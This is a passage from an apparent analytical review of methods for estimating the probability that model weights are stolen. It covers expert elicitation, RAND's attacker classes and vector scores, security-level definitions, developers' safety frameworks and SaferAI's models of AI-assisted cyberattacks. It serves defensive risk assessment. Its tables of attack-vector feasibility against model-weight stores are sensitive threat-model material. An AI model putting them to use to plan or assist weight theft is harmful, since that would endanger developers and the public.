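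The number is useful because anyone can check its origin, but it has some problems. One in a million is a yearly rate (83 cases over 33 years among some 2.6 million people), while the other leaves describe a single attack. It is also an average over millions of people whom no foreign service ever approached, so it may be far too low for 200 people whom an adversary has decided to recruit. Assuming that nine in ten escaped is also not really a worst case, since the leaf would be 0.02 if 99 in 100 did.

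For leaves without records, Bryant prefers a simple model of expert opinion to a direct guess. In his example, the attacker already controls one part of the drone's electronics and wants to attack another. Experts give a probability for each of 45 combinations of three factors: the attacker's goal (five options), the component's robustness (three) and the maturity of its design process (three). An earlier version had 720 combinations, too many for a survey. Bryant then fits a linear formula to the experts' answers and uses it to calculate the leaf's probability, which is 0.30 for a component of average robustness whose design process focused on compliance.

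Bryant cites research showing that such formulas generally predict better than the experts whose answers went into them. One reason is that people give different answers to the same question on different days, and the formula averages out these differences. But it can't remove an error that all the experts share, so if they all underestimate a certain kind of attack by a factor of ten, the formula will too.

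When Bryant has neither records nor a model, he asks specialists directly, preferably for a range they are 90 percent sure contains the true value, such as 1 to 15 percent, instead of a single figure such as 7 percent. He cites a finding that, with training, about 85 percent of people can give 90 percent ranges that contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. This shows that people can learn to express uncertainty, but not that they know much about a particular attack.

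Bryant thinks the main advantage of numbers is that tests can contradict them. Nobody can show that a rating of "medium" was wrong. Suppose analysts predict that each of ten independent attacks has a 7 percent chance of success, and testers then try all ten. If the predictions are right, the chance of three or more successes is less than 3 percent, so three successes would be good evidence that the predictions were too low. Bryant leaves this kind of validation on real, complex systems to future research. His drone and most of its numbers are invented, so the example shows how the calculation works but doesn't show that its answers are correct.

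### The Stockholm estimates

Researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm had by then spent years collecting expert estimates for such calculations. Much of their work concerned remote code execution, in which an attacker uses a software flaw to run their own program on someone else's machine. In *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) asked specialists how often such attacks succeed in 24 scenarios, 16 with attacks on servers and 8 with attacks on clients, the computers and programs that people use themselves. Comparing the answers across scenarios shows how much the experts think each condition matters. The researchers used Cooke's classical model to combine the answers, giving more weight to experts who had done well on seed questions.

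The number of scenarios limits how much detail such a study can include. Four conditions that are each present or absent make 16 scenarios, and seven make 128. The experts therefore have to estimate an average over everything the question leaves out, such as the software's exact version and how carefully it was configured.

Another KTH study, *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2011), kept these other conditions fixed by using a cyber defence exercise, in which teams attack and defend a network built for the purpose. Fifteen experts who took part in the exercise answered all the questions. The questions varied whether the attacker had access, whether the target's memory protection stopped data from running as a program, and whether the attacker had an exploit (ready-made code for using a flaw) for a flaw of high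 or medium severity. The experts considered access the most important of the three.

*Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) compared the experts' estimates with the outcomes of attacks that participants carried out in the exercise, and found the experts fairly inaccurate at this level of generality. Weighting them by their expertise seemed to help. The comparison is more informative than most because the experts knew the network and were asked about events they would soon see. However, it covers only 15 people and one exercise, in which the attackers had a few days and no reason to keep a valuable new method secret.

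The level of generality may explain part of the inaccuracy, and it also causes trouble in a tree. Suppose attacks of a certain kind succeed 90 percent of the time against half of all machines and 10 percent of the time against the other half, depending on details that the question doesn't mention. The best possible answer is then 50 percent. An analyst whose tree requires the attacker to break into two machines in turn would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and get 0.25. But if the same people set up both machines in the same way, the right answer is

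0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41.

The expert's estimate was correct and the multiplication still produced the wrong result, because the omitted details were a shared cause.

The KTH group used its estimates in CySeMoL, the Cyber Security Modeling Language. A company describes its machines, connections and defences, and the program calculates the probability that various attacks on them succeed. The estimates come with the model, so the company doesn't have to find experts to assess its own network. *The Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Sommestad, Ekstedt and Holm, 2013) reported a test in which the model's assessments were about as reasonable and correct as a security professional's. That would make it a cheap substitute for a consultant, but matching a professional is a modest standard given how the experts had done in the exercise. The model may share professionals' mistakes, and only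 a comparison with real intrusions would reveal them.

### 1,223 attempts

Two of the KTH researchers later measured success rates directly. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) tried 45 publicly available server exploits on machines where an automatic scan had suggested they might work. Eight of the 1,223 attempts succeeded (0.65 percent), all using the same exploit. The researchers concluded that attacking servers was still too complicated for novices who couldn't adapt the code to the target.

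If the attempts were independent, eight successes would put the true rate between about 0.3 and 1.3 percent. They weren't, because the outcome depended almost entirely on which exploit was used. The other 44 exploits never worked. Someone who treated every attempt as a fresh chance of 0.65 percent would calculate that 100 attempts on a network succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0065)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.48.

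An attacker may well fail after 100 attempts that don't include the one exploit that works, but may need only one attempt if they start with it. The number of attempts therefore overstates the sample size. For predicting what a new exploit will do, the experiment is closer to a sample of 45 with one success.

The result applies to novices who use public tools without changing them, and such attackers are near the bottom of RAND's scale of operational capacities. Skilled attackers would first find out what software the target runs and then adjust the exploit or write another. The measurement is also old. In 2017, a novice couldn't ask a language model to fix a failed exploit. Any success rate of this kind should be reported with its date and the type of attacker, and an analyst who still uses 0.65 percent is assuming that neither the tools nor the attackers have improved.

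The experiment nevertheless shows what good seed questions for security experts could look like. An analyst could describe the scan results and the exploits, ask experts how many of the 1,223 attempts succeeded, and compare their answers with the actual number, eight. Experts who thought of the many serious flaws on such machines might well guess hundreds. The analyst would have to use results that the experts hadn't already read about, and would need many separate experiments, since an expert could answer one question correctly by luck.

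### Verendel's criticism and the data since

In *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel reviewed research from 1981 to 2008 that tried to express security in numbers, and examined how researchers had validated their methods. He found it unclear whether most of the methods worked. Researchers had borrowed assumptions from economics and reliability theory, such as that events are independent, without showing that they held for attacks. They had also seldom compared their methods with one another or with data from systems in use. Verendel considered it risky to base decisions on unvalidated methods.

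The experiments at KTH addressed part of this criticism, and studies of larger datasets have since addressed more, for example by testing the assumption that breaches follow an exponential distribution. In *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), Holm analysed intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The times between intrusions fitted a log-normal distribution significantly better than an exponential one, and they tended to get shorter with each intrusion a computer had suffered. A model that assumes a constant rate would therefore underestimate the risk to a computer that intruders have already entered.

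This doesn't quite refute Jonsson and Olovsson, because they measured the hours that known attackers worked, while Holm had only calendar time. In Holm's data, one computer may have had more intrusions than another because it was weaker or because more people attacked it. His data also exclude undetected intrusions. That may not matter much to an owner who wants to know how often ordinary computers become infected, but undetected intrusions matter most when the concern is theft of secrets.

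Predictions of which flaws attackers will use have improved too. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, published by an international association of security teams called FIRST, gives each publicly known software flaw a probability that somebody will try to exploit it within the next 30 days. New data arrive every month, so its developers can check whether attackers try to exploit about a tenth of the flaws rated at 10 percent. Few security estimates are checked for calibration this regularly. But the score estimates the chance of an attempt anywhere in the world, not the chance that an attempt on a particular company succeeds, and it can't cover flaws that only the attacker knows about.

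Insurers know how many companies could have made a claim, so they can calculate a yearly rate, which is hard to calculate for cryptocurrency exchanges. That rate doesn't separate attempts from successes either. Claims also overrepresent attacks that victims notice, such as extortion by criminals who lock a company's files, because a company can't claim for a theft it doesn't know about, such as the copying of its designs.

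### From common attacks to rare ones

All these data sources are best for attacks that happen often, use known methods and target software that thousands of organisations run. An analyst assessing a store of model weights can use them to estimate some of the leaves, such as the chance that a criminal group gets into an ordinary office computer through a published flaw. The analyst can also score experts on such questions before asking them about anything else.

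There is much less evidence about operations that a state prepares for years against one target. Littlewood and colleagues expected this problem in 1993. They noted that engineers had had little success in proving very high levels of software reliability, and advised security researchers to begin with modestly secure systems, because only those would be breached often enough to study. More data of the same kind won't solve the problem, because the strongest attackers attack the best-defended systems only occasionally and try to leave no trace when they do.

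Suppose an attack tree has two routes to theft. The first uses common attacks, and its probability of success is known from good data to be 0.002 per campaign, give or take 10%. The second uses a method unknown to the defenders, and experts estimate its probability at anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.05. The total then lies between about 0.002 and 0.05. Measuring the first route perfectly would hardly narrow that range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second route, on which the experts' predictions have never been tested.

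## RAND's expert scores for the theft of model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) scores 38 ways of stealing a model's weights for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The opening section's figures on training costs and leaks come from the same report. The 190 scores draw on interviews with specialists, many of whom knew of state operations that have never become public. RAND produced the scores to decide which controls a developer needs against which attackers, not to supply a fault tree, though they resemble the inputs one would need.

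### Five classes of attacker

The operational capacities sort attacking operations by the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, insiders |
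| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top priorities of the most capable states |

Besides more money and staff, attackers at OC4 and OC5 have legal cover from their own state and can intercept communications. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. The same agency may therefore attack one company at OC4 and another at OC5, depending on how much it wants what each company has.

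OC3 is the most mixed class. It includes both criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher who may have little money and no hacking skills but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the controls overlap only partly.

### How RAND collected the scores

RAND interviewed 32 people. Six were government specialists in information security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and two were experts on insider threats. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six held other senior posts at those companies, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at them. More than half the panel had therefore worked at the companies that would have to pay for the controls. They knew the systems well, but may have found some expensive precautions harder to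 imagine than an intelligence officer would.

RAND compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, its term for ways of getting closer to the weights, from published sources and its interviewees. It included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if several experts testified to secret cases, or if most of those who commented thought it likely to emerge soon. Four of the nine categories of vectors cover conventional hacking. The other five cover attacks specific to AI systems, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, suppliers, and human intelligence such as bribery and extortion.

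The experts first estimated how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker. RAND then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections. Finally, it brought experts together in workshops to discuss the scores in person. This process resembles the Delphi method, except that the workshops weren't anonymous. Experts who see a tentative score before giving their own may stay too close to it.

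Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. If each had commented on ten vectors, each vector would have received about eight opinions on average. This was a sensible use of the experts' time, but an expert who left a score alone may have agreed with it or may have known nothing about the subject.

Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND couldn't calculate a true average and describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion. RAND didn't ask the experts seed questions (questions with known answers), so nobody knows which of them were well calibrated. It also published each score as a single number, which leaves out the kind of uncertainty that the NUREG-1150 panels expressed as distributions.

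### What the scores show

A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 3 means 40 to 60 percent and a 5 means more than 80 percent. The table lists eight of the 38 vectors.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a flaw unknown to the vendor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
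| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to networks cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Defeating the physical security of hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the 38 attack vectors, ten score above 1 for amateurs, 29 for criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3), and all 38 for the most capable states (OC5). Twenty vectors have the top score for OC5. The scores for OC3 and OC5 differ most where an attack needs patience and the backing of an organisation. For example, getting an agent hired and evading a building's entry controls each score 1 for OC3 and 5 for OC5.

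RAND warns that the nature of the attack could change very rapidly for seven vectors, including social engineering and all five that are specific to AI. The scores date from 2024. RAND defines its classes of attacker partly by headcount, so they will also need revising if software lets ten people do the work of a hundred.

### Where the experts agreed and split

The experts agreed much more closely on OC1 to OC3 than on OC4 and OC5. Their views also varied relatively little on conventional hacking, and far more on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence. Opinions differed especially on side-channel attacks, which recover data from physical traces such as a device's emissions, and on whether attackers have a large supply of flaws that vendors don't know about. Most experts agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about attacks specific to AI, and that insiders were a significant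 source of risk.

The experts agreed about weaker attackers, probably because more is publicly known about their attacks, although the Stockholm exercise showed that experts can misjudge even common attacks. They had different evidence about state operations. If one interviewee knows of secret cases and scores an attack vector at 5, while four others know only the public record and score it at 2, the average is 2.6. That rounds to 3, which none of them gave. Cooke's method could give more weight to the better-informed expert, but its seed questions might have to be secret too.

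Nevo and colleagues think the scores may well be too low. There are probably attack vectors that no defender knows about, and states can reuse tools they have already paid for, so an attack costs them less than its full development cost suggests. On the other hand, RAND disregarded opinions that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that criminals couldn't carry out an attack they had in fact carried out. This mostly raised scores, because a known case can refute the claim that an attack is infeasible, but nothing comparable can refute the claim that it is feasible.

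RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), applied the same five classes to the theft of research ideas. Its 20 experts split by profession over advanced physical protection. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth its cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered it essential against states. A panel's average on such a question therefore depends on how many experts from each profession the organisers invite.

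The follow-up also shows why an analyst needs to know what was on the questionnaire. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the ratings in one place as yes-or-no answers that they combined and converted to a five-point scale, and in another as ratings from 1 to 5. The two kinds of rating would mean different things. If 12 of 20 experts call an attack feasible, the result measures how many experts think it can work, but those 12 might all believe that it works only one time in ten.

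### Why the scores can't go straight into a fault tree

Because of how the scores are defined, an analyst cannot validly convert each one to the midpoint of its band, such as 0.7 for a 4, and use the results as the probabilities of basic events.

The experts were to assume that the victim is an average technology company with only the security tools that are available everywhere, roughly SL1. If a vector involves overcoming a particular defence, they were to assume that the company has that defence but no other additional ones. The probabilities should be lower for a developer that has spent years restricting access to its weights, but the scores don't show how much lower.

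An attack also counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain. Suppose an analyst connects three vectors through an OR gate and gives each a probability of 0.8, the bottom of the highest band. The result is

1 − (1 − 0.8)³ = 0.992,

or near certainty. This would be the probability of making some progress, assuming that the three vectors are independent. The probability of leaving with a usable copy could be far lower.

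An AND gate has the opposite problem and gives too low a probability. When scoring a vector, the experts had to consider whether the attacker could carry out any other attacks it depends on, so the score already includes those earlier steps. Suppose an attacker gets into the office network with probability 0.5 and, once there, reaches the next system with probability 0.8 (invented numbers). The second vector's overall probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Entering 0.5 and 0.4 into an AND gate gives 0.2, because the first step is counted twice.

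The scores include willingness as well as ability, because Nevo and colleagues asked whether the attacker would go ahead, given the costs and risks, if the attack were necessary to steal the weights. This explains the score of 2 for a military takeover at OC5. Treated as a basic event, that score would mean that an army seizes the data centre in at least one campaign in five. But the experts were considering a state with no easier way to get the weights, and the scores for other vectors suggest that a state would usually have several.

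It is also not entirely clear which attacker a score describes. A note to the scores refers to a single arbitrary actor from the class, but the instructions for interpreting them specify the actor in the class who is best at that attack. Under the second reading, the OC3 column combines an insider's access with a syndicate's hacking skills, so a tree built from it would describe an attacker with both. That is reasonable if a syndicate has recruited an employee but too pessimistic otherwise.

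The width of the bands matters most for a well-defended store, because nearly all the differences that a developer would pay for fall within the lowest band, a score of 1. That band includes controls that fail in one campaign out of six as well as those that fail in one out of a million. If a theft requires three independent failures, each scored at 1, its probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.2³ = 0.008.

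Even a correct score applies to a single operation. If ten attackers try independently and each has a 0.2 chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

An attack can therefore get RAND's lowest score, which RAND treats as meaning the attack is infeasible, and still be almost certain to succeed eventually. A weakness shared by all ten would lower the figure, but the score doesn't show whether they share one.

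An analyst building a tree can still use the list of attack vectors to check for missing branches, but the probabilities have to come from new questions about the actual store.

### From scores to security levels

RAND used the scores to assign controls to its five security levels. A control against a given vector belongs to the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that vector. For example, bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so controls against it start at SL3. Controls against agents who get themselves hired start at SL4. The last column of the table shows how many vectors first score above 1 at each step.

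| Level | What the system should do | New vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateurs | 10 |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most professional opportunists | 5 |
| SL3 | Likely thwart syndicates or insiders | 14 |
| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 8 |
| SL5 | Plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1 |

The only new vector at SL5 is military takeover, so this rule can't explain most of the difference between SL4 and SL5. The rule is based on when an attack becomes feasible, not on how much better a stronger attacker is at it. For instance, the score for access to isolated networks rises from 2 at OC4 to 4 at OC5, but the corresponding controls already belong to SL3. RAND filled in the rest by consulting the experts repeatedly. It also considered how controls interact and the need for several layers in case one fails.

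RAND's benchmark for each level lists the controls it estimates to be the minimum. SL1 includes multifactor authentication and a log of who accesses sensitive data. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off personal devices, and outsiders review the developer's security. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and software that lets staff use the weights but not easily copy them. Against the strongest attackers, RAND recommends measures that include completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave. In 2024, it considered such protection infeasible for a model that interacts with the internet, and thought the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and put in place.

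Nevo and colleagues say the benchmarks are guidance, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The definitions give no number for "likely" or "most", so one reader could take SL4 as a promise to stop 60 percent of standard state operations and another could take it as a promise to stop 95 percent. The SL5 definition is hedged further, since it covers systems about which one "could plausibly" make such a claim.

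Brass-Gershovich and colleagues came closer to measuring the reliability of controls. They asked experts to rate both how well the proposed measures worked and how feasible the attacks were. They compared the two ratings to calculate "gap scores", then used these to find where a level was too weak or stricter than necessary and adjusted it. A developer can use a gap score to decide where to add a control, but the score isn't a probability of theft.

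### Putting a number on a level

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, did attach a probability to the levels. The forecast, part of the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, treats the protection of weights separately from the protection of research secrets. A developer reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of preventing an attacker of the matching class from stealing them in under two months.

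Because the standard has a two-month deadline, whether a developer meets it depends partly on the size of the model. Dean assumes about two terabytes. Copying that much in two months requires an average speed of about 3 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. If a developer limited all outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, copying the whole file over the network would take about six months. The developer would then meet the two-month standard for theft over the network, although a thief who kept copying would still get the weights eventually, and the limit wouldn't slow somebody who carried out a storage device.

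Dean expects frontier models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink as AI research makes them more efficient. If that happened, a developer could drop a level without changing its defences, because a smaller file takes less time to copy.

Another definition, from informal discussion of "state-proof" security, requires an 80 to 90 percent chance that security holds for two years against a top-priority effort by a leading state. For comparison, if the attack is continuous and the monthly risk is constant, the probability of holding for one year under Dean's definition is 0.95⁶, or 74 percent.

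| Definition | Holds for two months | Holds for one year | Holds for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's levels | 95% | 74% | 54% |
| State-proof, lower end | 98% | 89% | 80% |
| State-proof, upper end | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Under these assumptions, Dean's 95 percent standard allows more than twice as much risk over two years as the other test, although it sounds stricter. But constant risk is a doubtful assumption for attackers who may prepare for a year before they touch the target. A store that nobody could break into within two months, but that a state could always break into within twelve months, would pass Dean's test and fail the other. The longer period fits OC5 better because RAND describes those operations as lasting years. Some security practitioners doubt that any set of controls could protect a file in regular use from such an attacker for that long.

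A developer can't determine from either definition whether it meets the standard. Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at the second level in December 2024, mainly because about 1,000 employees of such a company could work with the weights. Dean thought Google might be at the third. These are one outside forecaster's estimates. Dean used anonymous polls of professionals at security workshops for parts of the forecast, but polls can't replace tests of the controls.

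Dean's forecast also assumes that 0.5 percent of the people with access to a leading American developer's research secrets are spies or under coercion, roughly the rate among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. Published estimates of insider risk vary widely. At Dean's rate, the chance that at least one of 200 people is compromised is 63 percent. The chance is 0.2 percent at Bryant's worst-case rate for American defence staff, one in 100,000, and more than 99.9 percent at the 5 percent dishonesty rate assumed for the internet's root key.

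These rates describe different things. Bryant counted confirmed leakers in a huge workforce, Dean had in mind a small group that a rival state is actively targeting, and the root key's operator assumed a rate for its calculation. An analyst who uses one of them in a fault tree should first check which situation it describes, because the choice of rate could change the result more than any other number in the tree.

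### What developers promise

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on catastrophic risks that describes how they will protect dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

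Two of the criteria concern containment thresholds, which set how secure a model must be once it reaches a certain capability. One covers thresholds stated in words, and the other covers thresholds stated in numbers. Only two of the twelve companies scored above zero on the numerical criterion. One was Google DeepMind, which received 50 percent for citing RAND's security levels and tying them to its models' capabilities.

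A RAND security level specifies the attacker, which most promises do not, but it doesn't include a probability or a time period. To turn a level into a quantitative threshold, a company would have to add both, as Dean did.

Thresholds stated in words were often vaguer. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest with 90 percent. Under part of its framework, the weights should be secure enough to make theft "highly unlikely", whether the thief is an individual, a criminal group or a state. That phrase covers attackers from OC1 to OC5, whose chances of stealing the same weights would differ greatly. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. OpenAI scored 10 percent because it didn't state what level of containment would be sufficient.

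Companies described their security measures more specifically than what those measures should achieve. Amazon scored 74 percent for its containment measures, which it describes in almost three pages that name particular encryption standards. It also had the highest score, 50 percent, for showing that its measures meet their thresholds, because it uses mathematical proofs to check some of the measures. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantive plans for outsiders to verify that their containment was sufficient, and each scored 25 percent. xAI and Naver scored zero for containment measures.

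Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also allowed the companies to take competitors into account. Under its framework, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Such a clause may be reasonable, since guarding one model achieves less when an equally dangerous one is unprotected. But it means nobody can use the framework to derive a fixed limit on the probability of theft.

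These scores apply to the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, and companies revise their frameworks. For Anthropic, they used version 2.2, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with a third version, which moved away from promises to pause development unilaterally. The review measured what the documents commit to rather than how good the security is, so a company with excellent controls and a short document would score badly.

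Companies have a reason to avoid precise promises, because California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a number is easier to enforce than a phrase like "highly unlikely". Regulators would still find it hard to prove a violation, because a single theft could happen even if the company had kept the yearly probability below 1 percent, as promised.

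None of the twelve companies stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and damage. Stelling and colleagues illustrate what such a statement could look like: less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. A developer could work backwards from that to a limit on theft. If one theft in ten led to damage on that scale (an invented figure) and theft were the only cause of such damage, the developer could accept a theft probability of up to

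0.01 / 0.1 = 0.10 per year.

If half of all thefts did, the limit would be 2 percent.

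## Expert panels and simulated experts in AI risk models

SaferAI, which reviewed developers' frameworks, has also tried to calculate the kind of number they leave out. Its models rely heavily on expert judgement to estimate how much damage attackers could do with the help of AI. It started with a single step of one attack.

### From a test score to a probability

Developers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to measure what their AI systems can do. One benchmark, Cybench, contains 40 security puzzles from hacking competitions and lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each. A system's score shows which puzzles it can solve, but not how much it would help a criminal.

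Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked security experts to use benchmark results to estimate risk. In their scenario, criminals trick their way into a large American company by email, then try to build and install malware. Forecasters in another study had estimated a 25 percent chance that the malware step would succeed without AI. The experts considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty and, for each, estimated the step's chance of success if the criminals had an AI system that could solve that task but none harder.

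The workshop took two hours. For each task, experts had seven and a half minutes to study it and write an estimate, five minutes for discussion and two and a half to revise. Eleven of the 20 people invited accepted, but four of them missed all or part of the workshop, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who misunderstood the question. That left five estimates for each of the three hardest tasks. The experts worked in two groups, whose average revised estimates were as follows.

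| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Members of group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a system that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Members of group B thought that real malware work, unlike a self-contained puzzle, involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use an AI system well. When criminals don't have AI, the company's defences stop 75 percent of these attempts. Against criminals with the most capable system in the study, they would stop 62 percent by group B's estimates and 28 percent by group A's.

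Discussion seems to have produced some of the agreement within each group. On the last three tasks, the two remaining members of group B gave identical final answers. In group A, one expert raised their estimate for the fourth task from 40 to 55 percent after hearing the others, and might have lowered it in group B. The five experts' estimates for the hardest task average 58 percent. If the experts were a random sample and had answered independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for that average would be about 35 to 81 percent. That interval is probably too narrow, because the study in effect collected closer to two independent opinions than five.

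The experts asked how well defended the company was, how much time the criminals had and how good they were at using AI. They made different assumptions about whether the system could solve a task once or every time. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task only because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues concluded that more tasks of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, and recommended experiments that directly measure how much AI helps people carry out such work.

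### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

SaferAI then extended the approach to whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the factors without AI, choose indicators of AI capability, ask experts how the factors change with those indicators, and combine the answers. The basic equation is

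yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises these factors to 120 groups, 25 attempts, 3 percent and $600,000, the expected damage rises to $54 million. The total is 2.7 times as large even though no single factor grew by more than half.

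*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios that cover all five of RAND's classes of attacker, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails (OC1) to states that conduct espionage (OC5). The scenarios in between involve sabotage of infrastructure and ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt and steal a company's data and demand payment.

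To break down the probability of success, the researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. A scenario includes only tactics whose failure would stop the attack. Experts estimate each tactic's probability assuming the previous one succeeded, so four tactics at 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 give an overall probability of 0.06. This multiplication is valid even if the tactics aren't independent, but the experts have to keep the condition in mind. Some tactics split further into techniques, and the models distinguish between attackers who can try more than one technique and those who can try only one. If either of two techniques is enough and they work with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, an attacker who can try both succeeds with probability 0.44, while one who can try only the better technique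 succeeds with probability 0.3.

The researchers based their estimates without AI on past incidents and published statistics, and one specialist reviewed each model. They estimated the effect of AI from scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They compared the best AI systems of October 2025, which are no longer the best, with a hypothetical system that can solve every task used in the models.

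### The human panel and its spread

SaferAI used a human panel to estimate the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. It approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The model had ten factors and each benchmark supplied five tasks, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert. The experts used the IDEA protocol, giving a range with each estimate and revising their answers after an online discussion.

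The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they should if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation between this distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38, and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate of a factor with AI was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

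The researchers put the factors into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. They fitted a distribution to every answer and combined the distributions by Monte Carlo sampling, which means repeatedly drawing random values for all the factors and calculating the damage. In each run, they drew all the values from one randomly chosen expert's distributions. This preserves the pattern that an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a probability of 0.1 and another gives each 0.5. Averaging across the experts before multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Multiplying each expert's own answers first gives 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13.

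For this scenario, the average damage with AI was above the interquartile range (the middle half of the sampled outcomes), so at least three-quarters of the outcomes were below the average. A single expert can have this effect. If eight experts implied that AI would double the damage and the ninth implied a fiftyfold increase, the average would be a factor of 7.3, which alone would give a poor idea of what most of the panel thought.

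In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The espionage scenario, which is the closest to the theft of model weights, was one of the two exceptions. Its estimates came from a language model playing the part of experts, and part of the decrease seems to be an artefact. For quantities without a natural upper limit, SaferAI used a distribution whose average is

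(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose attackers without AI make at least 10 attempts, most likely 20 and at most 90, with an average of 30. If a simulated expert estimates 12, 22 and 32 for attackers with AI, the most likely value rises, but the average falls to 22 because the range no longer includes very high numbers. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed ranges in this way. They advise against using any of the exact results for decisions yet.

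### What a defender would have to change

These models estimate the annual harm that AI-assisted attackers do to all their victims. To estimate how reliable its own controls are, a developer instead needs the probability that one campaign against one store of weights succeeds. This calculation leaves out the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage.

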